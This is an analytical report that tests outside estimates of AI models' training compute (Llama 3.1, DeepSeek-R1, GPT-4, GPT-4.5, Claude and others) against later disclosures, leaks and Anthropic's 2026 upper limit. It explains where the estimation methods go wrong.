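
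Each level of difficulty needs its own count, because a combined count would depend mainly on how many easy cases it included. For example, ten open models with published inputs could bring the typical factor error close to 1, even if every estimate for a closed model was off by a factor of five.

### Totals, inputs and limits

If a developer publishes the total compute, the factor by which an estimate was off can be calculated exactly. Developers more often publish inputs to that total. The number of active parameters and the number of tokens together usually determine it closely. Chip-hours determine it less closely, because the total also depends on utilization. Denain and Wu assumed utilization of 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining on Nvidia's H800 chips, so the same number of chip-hours could mean totals that differ by a factor of 2.3. If a developer's chip-hours implied between 1.5e25 and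 3.5e25 FLOP, an earlier estimate of 2.5e25 would be off by a factor of 1.7 at most, so it would count as within a factor of two, but its exact error would be unknown. If a developer reveals only the parameter count, a comparison can test the analyst's guess about the model's size but not the compute estimate, because an error in the token count could have canceled an error in the size or added to it.

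A disclosed limit on training compute can only rule values out. If a developer announces that a model took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, an earlier estimate of 3e26 was too high by a factor of more than 3, and by a factor of 15 if the true value was 2e25. The limit doesn't settle whether an estimate of 5e25 was accurate. That estimate could be exactly right, or ten times too high if the true value was 5e24.

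An upper limit can also test an estimate's stated uncertainty. If Epoch had graded an estimate of 4e26 as Confident, its range would extend down to about 1.3e26, and a limit of 1e26 would rule out the whole range. If Epoch had graded it as Likely, the range would extend down to 4e25, so the true value could still be inside it.

An upper limit on the compute used for pretraining and reinforcement learning together also applies to pretraining alone, so it can refute a higher estimate of either the total or pretraining. But a limit on pretraining alone cannot refute a higher estimate of the total, because reinforcement learning might account for the difference.

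Anthropic's ceiling is also hard to compare with individual estimates because, as IT之家 reported, it applies to "most" of the Claude models released in 2026. By itself, it cannot show that an estimate for any particular model is wrong, but it can show that some estimates in a set are wrong. Suppose a developer released ten models and most of them, meaning at least six, were below the limit. If an analyst had put seven above it, at least three of those estimates were too high, although nobody outside the company could tell which.

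An upper limit on a model's training compute can reveal only overestimates. If an analyst estimated 1e24 FLOP for a model that actually took 9e25, the estimate would be 90 times too low but still consistent with a limit of 1e26. Comparisons with limits should therefore be counted separately from comparisons with published totals. Because a limit can show that an estimate is wrong but can't confirm that it is right, combining the two could make outsiders look less accurate and more prone to overestimation than they are.

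## How close were estimates for models whose figures were later published?

Few published figures can test an outside estimate, because outsiders rarely made one before the figure came out. Developers of open models usually release the weights, the token count and sometimes the chip-hours on the same day, so outsiders have nothing left to estimate. Of the models below, only DeepSeek-R1 allows a proper comparison between an earlier estimate and a later disclosure. Epoch AI estimated the compute for its reinforcement learning months before DeepSeek disclosed it, and the estimate was at least three times too high. Most of the other cases are reconstructions of what an analyst would have estimated from partial information. They test the methods and show which missing inputs cause the largest errors.

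### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on July 23, 2024. Meta's paper on the model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8e25 FLOP for pretraining. The usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives 3.79e25 FLOP, which rounds to the reported figure.

Outsiders could have come close in April. Meta had just released Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and said that one with more than 400 billion was still training. It had trained the smaller models on up to 15 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Current LLMs "undertrained by a factor of maybe 100-1000X or more"* (2024). If the large model was getting the same data, its compute would be:

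6 × 400e9 × 15e12 = 3.6e25 FLOP

The calculated figure is too low by a factor of 1.05, with about 1% coming from the parameter count and 4% from the token count. It is excluded from the score because it was calculated from April's information after the actual figure was published, and isn't a dated estimate that someone made beforehand.

It also makes the problem look easier than it was, because Meta had not said how much data the large model would get. A common rule of thumb, based on DeepMind's Chinchilla, was that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a given amount of compute. Developers often train small models on much more data than that because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. An analyst could reasonably have expected Meta to do this with the 8B and 70B models but follow the Chinchilla ratio for the large one. That gives 8 trillion tokens and 1.9e25 FLOP, half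 the true figure.

Meta did aim for roughly the most efficient size for its budget, but in its own experiments the best ratio was about 40 tokens per parameter, twice Chinchilla's. For a model with 405 billion parameters, that ratio gives about 16 trillion tokens, close to what the smaller models had used. So the simple assumption that all three models were trained on the same amount of data was right, though partly by luck.

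Meta's paper also allows a test of estimates that start from an earlier model. It describes the 3.8e25 FLOP as almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2. Multiplying Epoch AI's figure for that model, 8.1e23 FLOP, by 50 gives 4.1e25, which is 7% too high. The actual multiple is about 45 if one counts operations for both models. Such estimates can work well when the developer has published the earlier model's inputs.

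*On Llama 3 and Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Zuckerberg*, a LessWrong post from April 2024, reports calculations by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, of how much compute Llama 3 took. The post notes that his estimates differed somewhat and treats them as a range. Meta had already published the inputs to these calculations for the 8B and 70B models, so the results for those two don't count as forecasts.

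### What the chip-hours would have given

Meta also reported that Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours, out of 39.3 million for all three Llama 3.1 models. *Llama 3.1*, a page of technical notes, reproduces a slide on the chips' speed that Pavan Balaji showed at a supercomputing conference in 2024. Each chip performed 430 trillion operations per second when Meta used 8,192 chips and 400 trillion when it used 16,384. In a third setup, which split each text across 16 chips, the speed was 380 trillion. The H100's peak is 989 trillion, so utilization in the three setups was 43%, 40% and 38%.

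With those three values, the chip-time method gives 4.7e25, 4.4e25 and 4.2e25 FLOP. All are too high, by factors of 1.24, 1.16 and 1.10. The method would match the published total if the chips averaged 35% of their peak over all the reported hours.

Part of the gap arises because the published total leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which add about 4% for a model of this width (16,384) and texts of 8,192 tokens. The rest probably comes from time lost to machine failures and restarts, which is included in the chip-hours but not reflected in Balaji's speeds. Meta put its effective training time at above 90%. If the chips ran at 40% of peak for 90% of the hours, they performed about 3.95e25 operations, which matches the published total once the 4% for attention is added.

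An outsider who had the chip-hours but not the slide would have had to assume a utilization rate. Meta and DeepSeek have published both chip-hours and the inputs for operation counting for several models, so we can compare estimates made this way with operation counts. The table assumes 40% utilization (the middle of Epoch's typical range) and each chip's peak 16-bit speed.

| Model | Chip-hours (millions) | Compute from operation counting (FLOP) | Compute from chip-hours at 40% (FLOP) | Factor error | Utilization that would match |
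|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 1.72 (A100) | 8.4e23 | 7.7e23 | 1.1, too low | 43% |
| Llama 3-70B | 6.4 (H100) | 6.3e24 | 9.1e24 | 1.4, too high | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 (H100) | 3.8e25 | 4.4e25 | 1.2, too high | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.66 (H800) | 3.3e24 | 3.8e24 | 1.2, too high | 35% |

All four estimates would have been well within a factor of two. Three would have been too high, probably because analysts base utilization on speeds that developers measure while training is running smoothly, then apply it to all hours, including those when it isn't. Assuming 35% utilization would have kept all four within a factor of 1.3, but the best value is easy to pick after seeing the answers, and four models from two companies are a small sample.

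Using the wrong peak speed causes a larger error. On July 6, 2024, less than three weeks before Meta released Llama 3.1, Nesov (2024), in *Musings on LLM Scale (Jul 2024)*, estimated the compute for a $100 million training run. He assumed 25,000 H100s, about the size of Meta's new clusters, running for 80 days at 30% utilization, and got 9e25 FLOP. He was not estimating Llama 3.1, but as an estimate of Meta's run, his figure would have been 2.4 times too high. This was mostly because he took the H100's 16-bit peak speed to be 2e15 operations per second, about double the real one. His chip-hours were also 1.6 times Meta's, while his low utilization and some rounding reduced the gap. Nesov noticed that a figure from SemiAnalysis was half of his and correctly suspected that a footnote about sparsity in the chip's specification explained the difference.

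The number format can cause an error of the same size. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit ones. An analyst who knew this and assumed that V3's chips ran at the same 40% of their 8-bit peak speed would have estimated 7.6e24 FLOP, 2.3 times too high. An analyst who assumed 16-bit training would have come closer, because the chips ran at far less than 40% of their 8-bit peak.

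The values treated as true can also be wrong. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (September 2024) lists Llama 3-70B at 6.3e24 FLOP and credits the figure to Rahman and colleagues, who compiled it at Epoch. Compared with Epoch's later averaged entry of 7.9e24, that figure would appear 20% too low, even though it was the more accurate of the two.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3's parameter and token counts when it released the model in December 2024. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) lists them as 671 billion parameters, about 37 billion of them active, and 14.8 trillion tokens. At roughly 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training took 6 × 37e9 × 14.8e12, or about 3.3e24 FLOP.

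V3 is not scored because it has no dated outside estimate from before its release. Later papers don't always distinguish published totals from calculated ones. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes 3.3e24 FLOP as reported by DeepSeek, in the same line as Meta's 3.8e25, but only Meta published a total. The DeepSeek figure comes from multiplying published inputs. The study of sovereign models uses 3.0e24 as a budget comparable to V3's. The differences are small, but neither 3.3e24 nor 3.0e24 is independent evidence about V3.

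R1 is the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3 by reinforcement learning and released in January 2025. DeepSeek's first paper on R1 did not report how much compute the reinforcement learning took. Epoch AI estimated soon afterwards that it had taken about 6e23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that it had used 147,000 H800-hours, which it valued at $294,000. About 101,000 of those hours went to R1-Zero (an experimental forerunner), 41,000 to R1 and 5,000 to preparing training data.

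Epoch's estimate was 3.4 times too high in dollars. In FLOP, the error depends on utilization, which DeepSeek did not report for this stage. If utilization was 35% of the chips' 16-bit peak, as in V3's pretraining, the 147,000 hours come to 1.8e23 FLOP and the estimate was 3.3 times too high. Utilization was probably lower, because the model spends much of reinforcement learning generating answers, and chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at pretraining. At 15% utilization, the estimate would be 7.6 times too high. Both FLOP comparisons count all 147,000 hours. If only the 41,000 hours for R1 itself are counted, the estimate was about 12 times too high at 35% utilization.

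The error must have come mainly from Epoch's estimate of the amount of text, because Epoch knew how many active parameters the model had, and the number of operations per parameter varies little. At eight operations per active parameter for each token, Epoch's 6e23 FLOP corresponds to 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's chip-hours, at 35% utilization, would be enough for about 600 billion tokens.

The mistake has little effect on the estimate of R1's total training compute, because it applies to a small part of that total. Adding V3's pretraining gives 3.9e24 FLOP with Epoch's estimate and about 3.5e24 with DeepSeek's disclosure, a factor error of 1.1. This is a fair reason to trust estimates of the total more than estimates of the separate stages, but only while pretraining accounts for most of the compute. If a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and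 an analyst overestimates the reinforcement learning by a factor of 3.3, the estimated total will be about 2.2 times the true figure.

### Models with half the inputs

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. The model has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active. OpenAI said that training took 2.1 million H100-hours but did not publish the number of tokens. The chip-time method gives 2.2e24 to 3.7e24 FLOP at the typical utilization of 30% to 50%.

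Even the lower figure looks high. A model with 5.1 billion active parameters would need to process about 73 trillion tokens to use 2.2e24 FLOP, twice the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for its Qwen3 models. If OpenAI also used 36 trillion, the total was 1.1e24 FLOP and utilization was only about 15%. Utilization that low is quite possible, because mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently and the reported hours may include a lot of reinforcement learning. Plausible totals based on the disclosure therefore differ by more than a factor of three. OpenAI gave the hours at launch, so there is no earlier estimate to compare with them.

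xAI did the reverse with Grok-1. It released the weights in March 2024 but not the number of tokens or the chip-hours. Interconnects' *Llama 3*, a newsletter post from the following month, gives 314 billion parameters with about 80 billion active. Knowing the active count removes a possible error of about four times, but the tokens are still missing, and models differ enormously in how much data they get for their size:

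| Model | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 400 |
| Trinity Large | 1,300 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,500 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21,000 |

Grok-1 would have taken 1.5e24 FLOP to train at Llama's ratio of training data to parameters, or 1.5e25 at DeepSeek-V3's. The lower figure is more likely, because developers were using less data when xAI trained the model in 2023. But released weights alone aren't enough to estimate training compute, even to within a factor of ten.

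The same problem keeps Grok-2 out of the score, although in this case an estimate did precede the release. Epoch AI had published its figure of 3.0e25 FLOP by mid-2025, and xAI released the weights that August, again without the token count. The weights show the model's size, but Epoch had based its estimate on hardware and training time, so the release neither confirms nor corrects it. Epoch labels the figure "High-precision", the same label it gives its figure for Llama 3.1 405B. The Llama figure matches a published total, but there is still no published total for Grok-2.

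Most other open models of 2025 and 2026, by contrast, have no dated forecast to compare with later calculations. For Qwen3, Trinity Large, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and IBM's Granite 4.0, *UberWeb* calculates training compute by multiplying public inputs, but these calculations were made after the models' release.

### Llama 4 and the danger of counting chips

The largest error among the reconstructions comes from assuming that a developer will use all the hardware it has. Before Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, observers expected its largest model to be trained on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilization for 90 days, 100,000 H100s would perform 3.1e26 FLOP. Meta described Behemoth, which was still in training, as having 288 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens. Epoch's preliminary estimate from those inputs is 5.2e25 FLOP, one-sixth of the hardware-based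 estimate.

Utilization explains almost none of the gap between the two Behemoth figures, 3.1e26 and 5.2e25 operations. Meta said it was using 32,000 chips at 390 trillion operations per second each, which is 39% of the 16-bit peak. The number of chips accounts for a factor of 3.1. At that speed, training would take about 48 days rather than 90, which accounts for the remaining factor of 1.9. Neither figure qualifies for the score, because the 3.1e26 is a reconstruction and the 5.2e25 describes an unfinished run.

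Extrapolating from Meta's previous flagship would also have failed. Maverick, the largest Llama 4 model that Meta released that April, has 400 billion parameters, but only 17 billion are active. Training it on 22 trillion tokens took about 2.2e24 FLOP, about a seventeenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B the year before.

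## How good are the GPT-4 estimates, which OpenAI has never confirmed?

Outsiders usually put GPT-4's training compute at 2e25 to 3e25 FLOP, and the two best-known figures differ by only 2%. OpenAI hasn't disclosed a figure to check these estimates against, so their reliability depends on where their inputs came from, and most of those inputs seem to trace back to a single leak in July 2023.

### An estimate from the time of the launch

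When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a commenter on LessWrong applied the chip-time method to the few facts in circulation. An investment bank's note had mentioned 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. (The commenter credited JP Morgan, but the note that another user linked to was from Morgan Stanley.) OpenAI had written that it spent eight months on safety research and other preparation before the launch, which meant that training had ended by about August 2022. The commenter assumed that the same machine had trained GPT-3.5 first, leaving three or four months at most for GPT-4. At 300e12 operations per second per chip and 50% utilization, a 90-day run gives:

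25,000 × 300e12 × 0.5 × 90 × 86,400 = 2.9e25 FLOP

The commenter rounded this to 3e25. Another user objected that OpenAI had probably finished GPT-3.5 much earlier, leaving six months or more for GPT-4. A run of 180 days would double the unrounded estimate to 5.8e25.

One suggestion in the same discussion was that the model had 200 to 300 billion parameters and was trained on 3 to 5 trillion tokens. Operation counting then gives 3.6e24 to 9.0e24 FLOP, less than a third of the chip-time estimate. So before the leak, reasonable guesses ranged from 3.6e24 to 5.8e25 FLOP, a factor of about 16.

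### The leak

In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model with eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the AI software PyTorch, replied that he might have heard the same, and guessed that such information gets "passed around" but no one wants to say it aloud. The Decoder reported both remarks in *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) and judged the rumor credible.

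A much fuller account followed on July 10, when SemiAnalysis published Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. They said they had gathered the information "from many sources" but named none of them in the free part of the article. The details were behind a paywall, but they soon appeared in a Twitter thread, since deleted. A copy of the thread survives in Thompson (2023), in *GPT-4*, a page of running notes on the model. It gives these figures:

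| Quantity | Leaked figure |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | about 1.8 trillion |
| Experts | 16, with about 111 billion parameters each |
| Experts used for each token | 2 |
| Shared parameters, used for every token | about 55 billion |
| Active parameters | about 280 billion |
| Training tokens, including repeats | about 13 trillion |
| Chips | about 25,000 A100s |
| Training time | 90 to 100 days |
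| Utilization | about 32% to 36% |
| Training compute | about 2.15e25 FLOP |

The active parameter count follows from the other figures, since two experts and the shared parameters add up to 277 billion. Operation counting then gives:

6 × 280e9 × 13e12 = 2.18e25 FLOP

The chip-time method uses the A100's peak 16-bit speed of 312e12 operations per second. The lowest leaked values, 90 days at 32% utilization, give 1.9e25 FLOP, and the highest, 100 days at 36%, give 2.4e25. The leaked total of 2.15e25 is near the middle of that range and within 2% of the operation count.

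If the leak is right, the LessWrong commenter's estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.4. Nearly all of the error came from assuming 50% utilization, since the commenter's chip count and training time both match the leak.

### Why the two methods agree

The two methods probably don't use separate evidence, so their agreement may not support either estimate. At full speed, 25,000 A100s would perform 6.07e25 operations in 90 days and 6.74e25 in 100 days. Dividing the operation count of 2.18e25 by these totals gives utilization of 36% and 32%, exactly the leaked range.

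Someone, perhaps one of OpenAI's own engineers, probably calculated the utilization from the parameters, tokens, chips and days. The chip-time estimate would then already contain the operation count, so the two would agree even if the token count were wrong. If the real number of tokens was 26 trillion, for example, the true total and the true utilization would both be twice as high, but an outsider working from the leak would still get about 2.2e25 from both methods.

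The leaked figures agree with one another, so whoever put them together knew how they should relate and didn't make up each number separately. That makes the leak more credible, though a careful analyst could have produced an equally consistent set by starting from a few rumors and filling in the rest.

The thread also overstates the computation needed to process one token by a factor of a thousand, giving about 560 trillion operations when 280 billion active parameters need only about 560 billion. Its training cost of $63 million, at $1 per chip-hour, implies that 25,000 chips ran for 105 days, slightly longer than the stated 90 to 100. Neither discrepancy changes the compute total. The public figures come from a summary of a paywalled report, and the summary mixes the report's claims with its writer's own opinions about the training data.

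The total may also omit the compute used to train GPT-4 to process images. According to the thread, OpenAI trained the model on roughly another 2 trillion tokens for this purpose after the text pretraining. With 280 billion active parameters, that would add about 3.4e24 FLOP and bring the total to 2.5e25. The addition could be larger because the image components had parameters of their own.

Hotz's earlier rumor gives nearly the same total number of parameters as the leak but a different number of experts. Compute depends on how many parameters each token uses, so the similar totals don't confirm the leak's compute figure. With eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, training on 13 trillion tokens would take 1.7e25 FLOP if each token passes through one expert (220 billion parameters) and 3.4e25 if it passes through two (440 billion). The rumors before the leak also disagreed about total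 size. Thompson cites a March 2023 report in the news outlet Semafor, based on eight people familiar with OpenAI's history, that put GPT-4 at 1 trillion parameters. Thompson himself estimates that the training data was 16 trillion tokens, which would raise the operation count to 2.7e25.

### Epoch's figure

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1e25 FLOP to train, based on the training hardware and the length of the run. Epoch grades the estimate Speculative, which implies a 90% interval from about 6.8e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP. People who quote the estimate usually leave out this range. The bottom of the range is about twice GPT-3's compute, and the top is higher than Epoch's estimate for Grok 3, which xAI released two years later.

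Epoch's database figure appears to depend on the leak too. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, took GPT-4's training time from Epoch's database and gave it as 90 to 100 days, the same range as in the Twitter thread. If Epoch used the leaked duration and chip count, its agreement with the leaked total is only a check on its arithmetic. If OpenAI had trained GPT-4 for 150 days on those chips at the same utilization, both figures would be too low by a factor of about 1.6 but would still agree.

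People who take GPT-4's compute from Epoch are all repeating the same estimate, and the more often they repeat it, the easier it is to forget that it is an estimate. Lee states the training time as fact and calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta could do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size each month. If GPT-4 took twice as much compute as Epoch estimates, the number would be about 12.

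### Evidence from outside the leak

Nvidia made the chips that OpenAI reportedly used, so its chief executive, Jensen Huang, might have had inside knowledge. In his March 2024 keynote, he said OpenAI's latest model had about 1.8 trillion parameters, according to the transcript in *Think in Context*. Later in the speech, he said that training a 1.8-trillion-parameter GPT model on 25,000 chips of the A100's generation had "apparently" taken three to five months, and that about 8,000 of the newer Hopper chips could do it in 90 days. If those were H100s running at 40% utilization, they would perform 2.5e25 operations in that time, close to the leaked total.

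But Huang was speaking eight months after the leak, and "apparently" suggests that he was repeating something he had heard. He also gave a compute total for a model of this size. ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* reported it as 30 billion quadrillion operations, or 3e25, but in the transcript he goes up to 50 billion quadrillion. He explained the total as the number of parameters multiplied by "several trillion" tokens. The usual formula gives 3e25 to 5e25 if all 1.8 trillion parameters are active and the model trains on about 3 to 5 trillion tokens. The leak instead has 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, so the rough match between his total and the leak's may be a coincidence.

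Huang used the 1.8 trillion figure again a few months later at the Computex trade show to describe a model like GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Blackwell can train GPT-4 in 10 days*. Because both mentions came from Nvidia, the second adds almost no evidence for the figure.

OpenAI's own remarks are vaguer. At an MIT event in April 2023, someone asked Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million. He answered that it was more than that, Wired reported. The leaked cost is only $63 million, but it assumes a price of $1 per chip-hour. The leaked chip count and duration come to 54 to 60 million chip-hours, which would cost $100 million at about $1.70 to $1.85 an hour. Altman may also have been including experiments or salaries. His answer is therefore consistent with the leaked amount of compute, but it is also consistent with a larger amount.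 If OpenAI paid $1 an hour, $100 million would have covered 100 million A100-hours, which would give 3.8e25 FLOP at 34% utilization.

OpenAI's budget gives a loose upper limit on GPT-4's training compute. According to leaked financial figures, the company projected spending about $416 million on computing and data in 2022, the year it trained GPT-4. Even if all of that had gone to the final run at $1 per A100-hour, it would have paid for about 1.6e26 FLOP at the leaked utilization. OpenAI also had to pay for experiments and for running its existing products, so the real figure was probably far lower. This argument doesn't use the leaked architecture, but it depends on an assumed price and on documents that outsiders can't check.

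Epoch estimates that GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, was trained with 2.2e25 FLOP. This estimate is based on benchmark scores, so it depends less on the leak than Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 itself. But this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it, and the two versions may not have used the same amount of training compute.

Inflection said that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40% as much compute as GPT-4, which suggests a slightly higher figure. If Epoch is right that Inflection-2.5 took at least 1.0e25 FLOP, GPT-4 took at least 2.5e25. But Inflection may have taken its GPT-4 figure from a public estimate based on the leak, in which case its statement isn't independent evidence.

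The 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many internal emails and text messages public, but they mostly concern the company's governance and funding, and none is known to include a figure for GPT-4's training compute. OpenAI has not given one in its later publications either.

GPT-4's training compute was therefore probably a few times 1e25 FLOP. Apart from the low guess made at launch, the alternative estimates above range from 1.7e25 to 5.8e25, all within a factor of three of Epoch's figure of 2.1e25. The second digit of Epoch's figure is much less well supported, so the figure is too imprecise to show whether GPT-4 took more compute than another model of about the same size.

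### Later models from OpenAI, Google and xAI

The GPT-4 leak was unusually detailed. For later closed models, estimators have less to copy from each other, and their figures are further apart. The table compares the figures Epoch lists with other estimates. The other estimates for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and GPT-4o come from comments on LessWrong. The GPT-4.5 estimate assumes 40% utilization and uses Epoch's own estimates of the hardware and training time, and the Grok 3 estimate multiplies Epoch's figure for Grok 2 by Musk's "10X".

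| Model | Epoch's listed figure (FLOP) | Other estimate (FLOP) | Larger divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0e25 | 8e25 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8e25 | 1e26 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4e25 | 1.2e26 to 5.6e26 | 1.9 to 8.8 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6e26 | 3.0e26 | 1.5 |

For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, reports disagree even about the number of chips. The Information reported that Google used 77,000 of its TPU v4 chips, while SemiAnalysis described 14 groups of 4,096, or about 57,000. These counts differ by a factor of 1.3, and estimating the compute also requires guessing the length of the run and the utilization.

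The disagreement over GPT-4o is about whether to infer its training compute from the hardware OpenAI could have used. Epoch AI gave an 80% range of 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP for the model. A LessWrong post's estimate of 1e26 is twice the top of that range. The post starts from a training system of about 32,000 H100s, which Microsoft could plausibly have provided by late 2023, and argues that OpenAI would have been foolish not to use it. It also infers from the price OpenAI charged that GPT-4o had about 100 billion active parameters.

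Another commenter pointed out that the estimate's figures were inconsistent. Its first version gave 45 to 65 trillion tokens, but training 100 billion parameters on 65 trillion tokens takes only 3.9e25 FLOP. The author kept the total and raised the token count to between 135 and 190 trillion, suggesting that OpenAI could have trained on the same data several times. The new count is roughly four or five times the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen3. The commenter also objected to the method, since OpenAI was short of chips and might have had better uses for them than a slightly better GPT-4o. Meta's Llama 4 gives this objection some support, because an estimate based on the hardware that observers expected would have been about six times too high.

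Epoch's figures imply two very different estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute. Its listed figure of 6.4e25 FLOP comes from benchmark scores. For its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch estimated that OpenAI had used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilization, the low ends of both ranges give 1.2e26 FLOP and the high ends give 5.6e26. Even the smallest cluster and shortest run would give 6.4e25 only if utilization were about 21%. Epoch said it had more evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and training time than about its compute in FLOP, which is a reason to prefer the higher range.

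Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that GPT-4.5 needed more compute than any one cluster could supply, so OpenAI trained it across several, according to the notes in *GPT 4.5*. This also suggests a very large run, but it complicates Epoch's hardware estimate, which relied partly on satellite images of one Microsoft site in Arizona. Counting the chips at that site would miss any clusters elsewhere.

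The choice between Epoch's two figures for GPT-4.5 also affects the count of models above 1e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) describes Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in Epoch's data with an estimate above that level. With the hardware-based figure, GPT-4.5 would be above it too.

Epoch estimates that Grok 3's training used 4.6e26 FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100s about 135 days at 40% utilization. Epoch labels both this estimate and its Grok 2 estimate "High-precision", but no disclosure has confirmed or contradicted either one.

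Epoch AI has published no figure for GPT-5's training compute, only a comparison with GPT-4.5. Its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that new methods for training reasoning models let OpenAI get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. It adds that scaling those methods up to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken experiments and data that OpenAI lacked time for, because competitors were pressing it to release a model. The argument makes it plausible that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5, but it gives little indication of how much GPT-5 took, because estimates for GPT-4.5 range from 6.4e25 to 5.6e26 FLOP.

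## What have Anthropic's statements shown about estimates for Claude?

Anthropic has not published the total compute used to train any Claude model. It has given rough costs for two of them and, in December 2026, an upper limit for most of the models it released that year. The costs are too vague to show whether anyone's estimate was close. The limit is more useful, because at least one analyst had put the Opus 4 models well above it.

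### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, by then the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train". A commenter on LessWrong converted that into FLOP with a low and a high value for each assumption:

| Assumption | Low estimate | High estimate | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | $40 million | $80 million | 2 times |
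| Price per H100-hour | $4 | $2 | 2 times |
| Utilization | 30% | 50% | 1.7 times |
| Number format | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2 times |
| Training compute | 1.1e25 FLOP | 1.4e26 FLOP | 13 times |

The commenter rounded the range to between 1e25 and 1e26 FLOP and took 4e25 as the best guess. All four assumptions matter about equally, so even if one were known, the high end of the range would still be six to eight times the low end.

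Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained with 3.6e25 FLOP. This is close to the middle of the range implied by the training cost, so Amodei's remark gives the estimate some support. But the remark would have supported an estimate of 1.5e25 or 1e26 FLOP just as well.

Another LessWrong comment shows how much an estimate can depend on the assumed price of compute. Starting from a figure of about $100 million that Amodei had mentioned in June 2024, the commenter got 7e25 to 1e26 FLOP at $2 per H100-hour. The commenter added that Amazon, whose data centers Anthropic uses, charges more, and that at Amazon's prices the total might be no higher than 4e25 FLOP.

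Amodei added that Anthropic had not trained the model "in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model". Developers sometimes use a large model to produce training data for a smaller one, and the large model's compute then doesn't appear in the smaller one's total. Amodei's remark rules this out for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic has made no such statement about its 2026 Claude models.

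Epoch estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4e25 FLOP to train. This is roughly the geometric mean of a range that Epoch derived from Anthropic's comments on the model's cost, so the estimate is mostly Anthropic's statement converted into FLOP. Anthropic also told Ethan Mollick in early 2025 that the model wasn't a 1e26 FLOP model, which is consistent with the estimate but doesn't test it independently.

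Later evidence suggests that Epoch was at least right to give the two Sonnet models similar totals. When Anthropic published its pretraining losses in December 2026, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had the same value, 0.279, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic built all three on the same pretrained model, or on very similar ones. The losses don't show how much compute Anthropic used for reinforcement learning, which may have differed a lot between the three.

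### The limit for the models of 2026

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute Anthropic needs to train its models. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", had taken less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and many had taken considerably less. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the same that day in an article replying to OpenAI, which had published its own pretraining losses two weeks earlier.

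Anthropic has an interest in this claim because a low compute figure for capable models supports its argument that regulators should look at what models can do as well as at training compute. Nobody outside the company has checked the claim yet. That could change, since Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data and have them monitor measures such as how it allocates compute.

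McCandlish said that most of the models released in 2026, a group that includes the small Haiku and Sonnet models, were below 1e26 FLOP. Some of the models below that limit had advanced the frontier, but he did not say that most frontier models were below it. backslashN nevertheless summarized the statement as saying that Anthropic's frontier models mostly stay below 1e26 FLOP, and a heading in the 机器之心 report reads much the same way. Vladimir Nesov corrected backslashN in a reply and concluded that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more.

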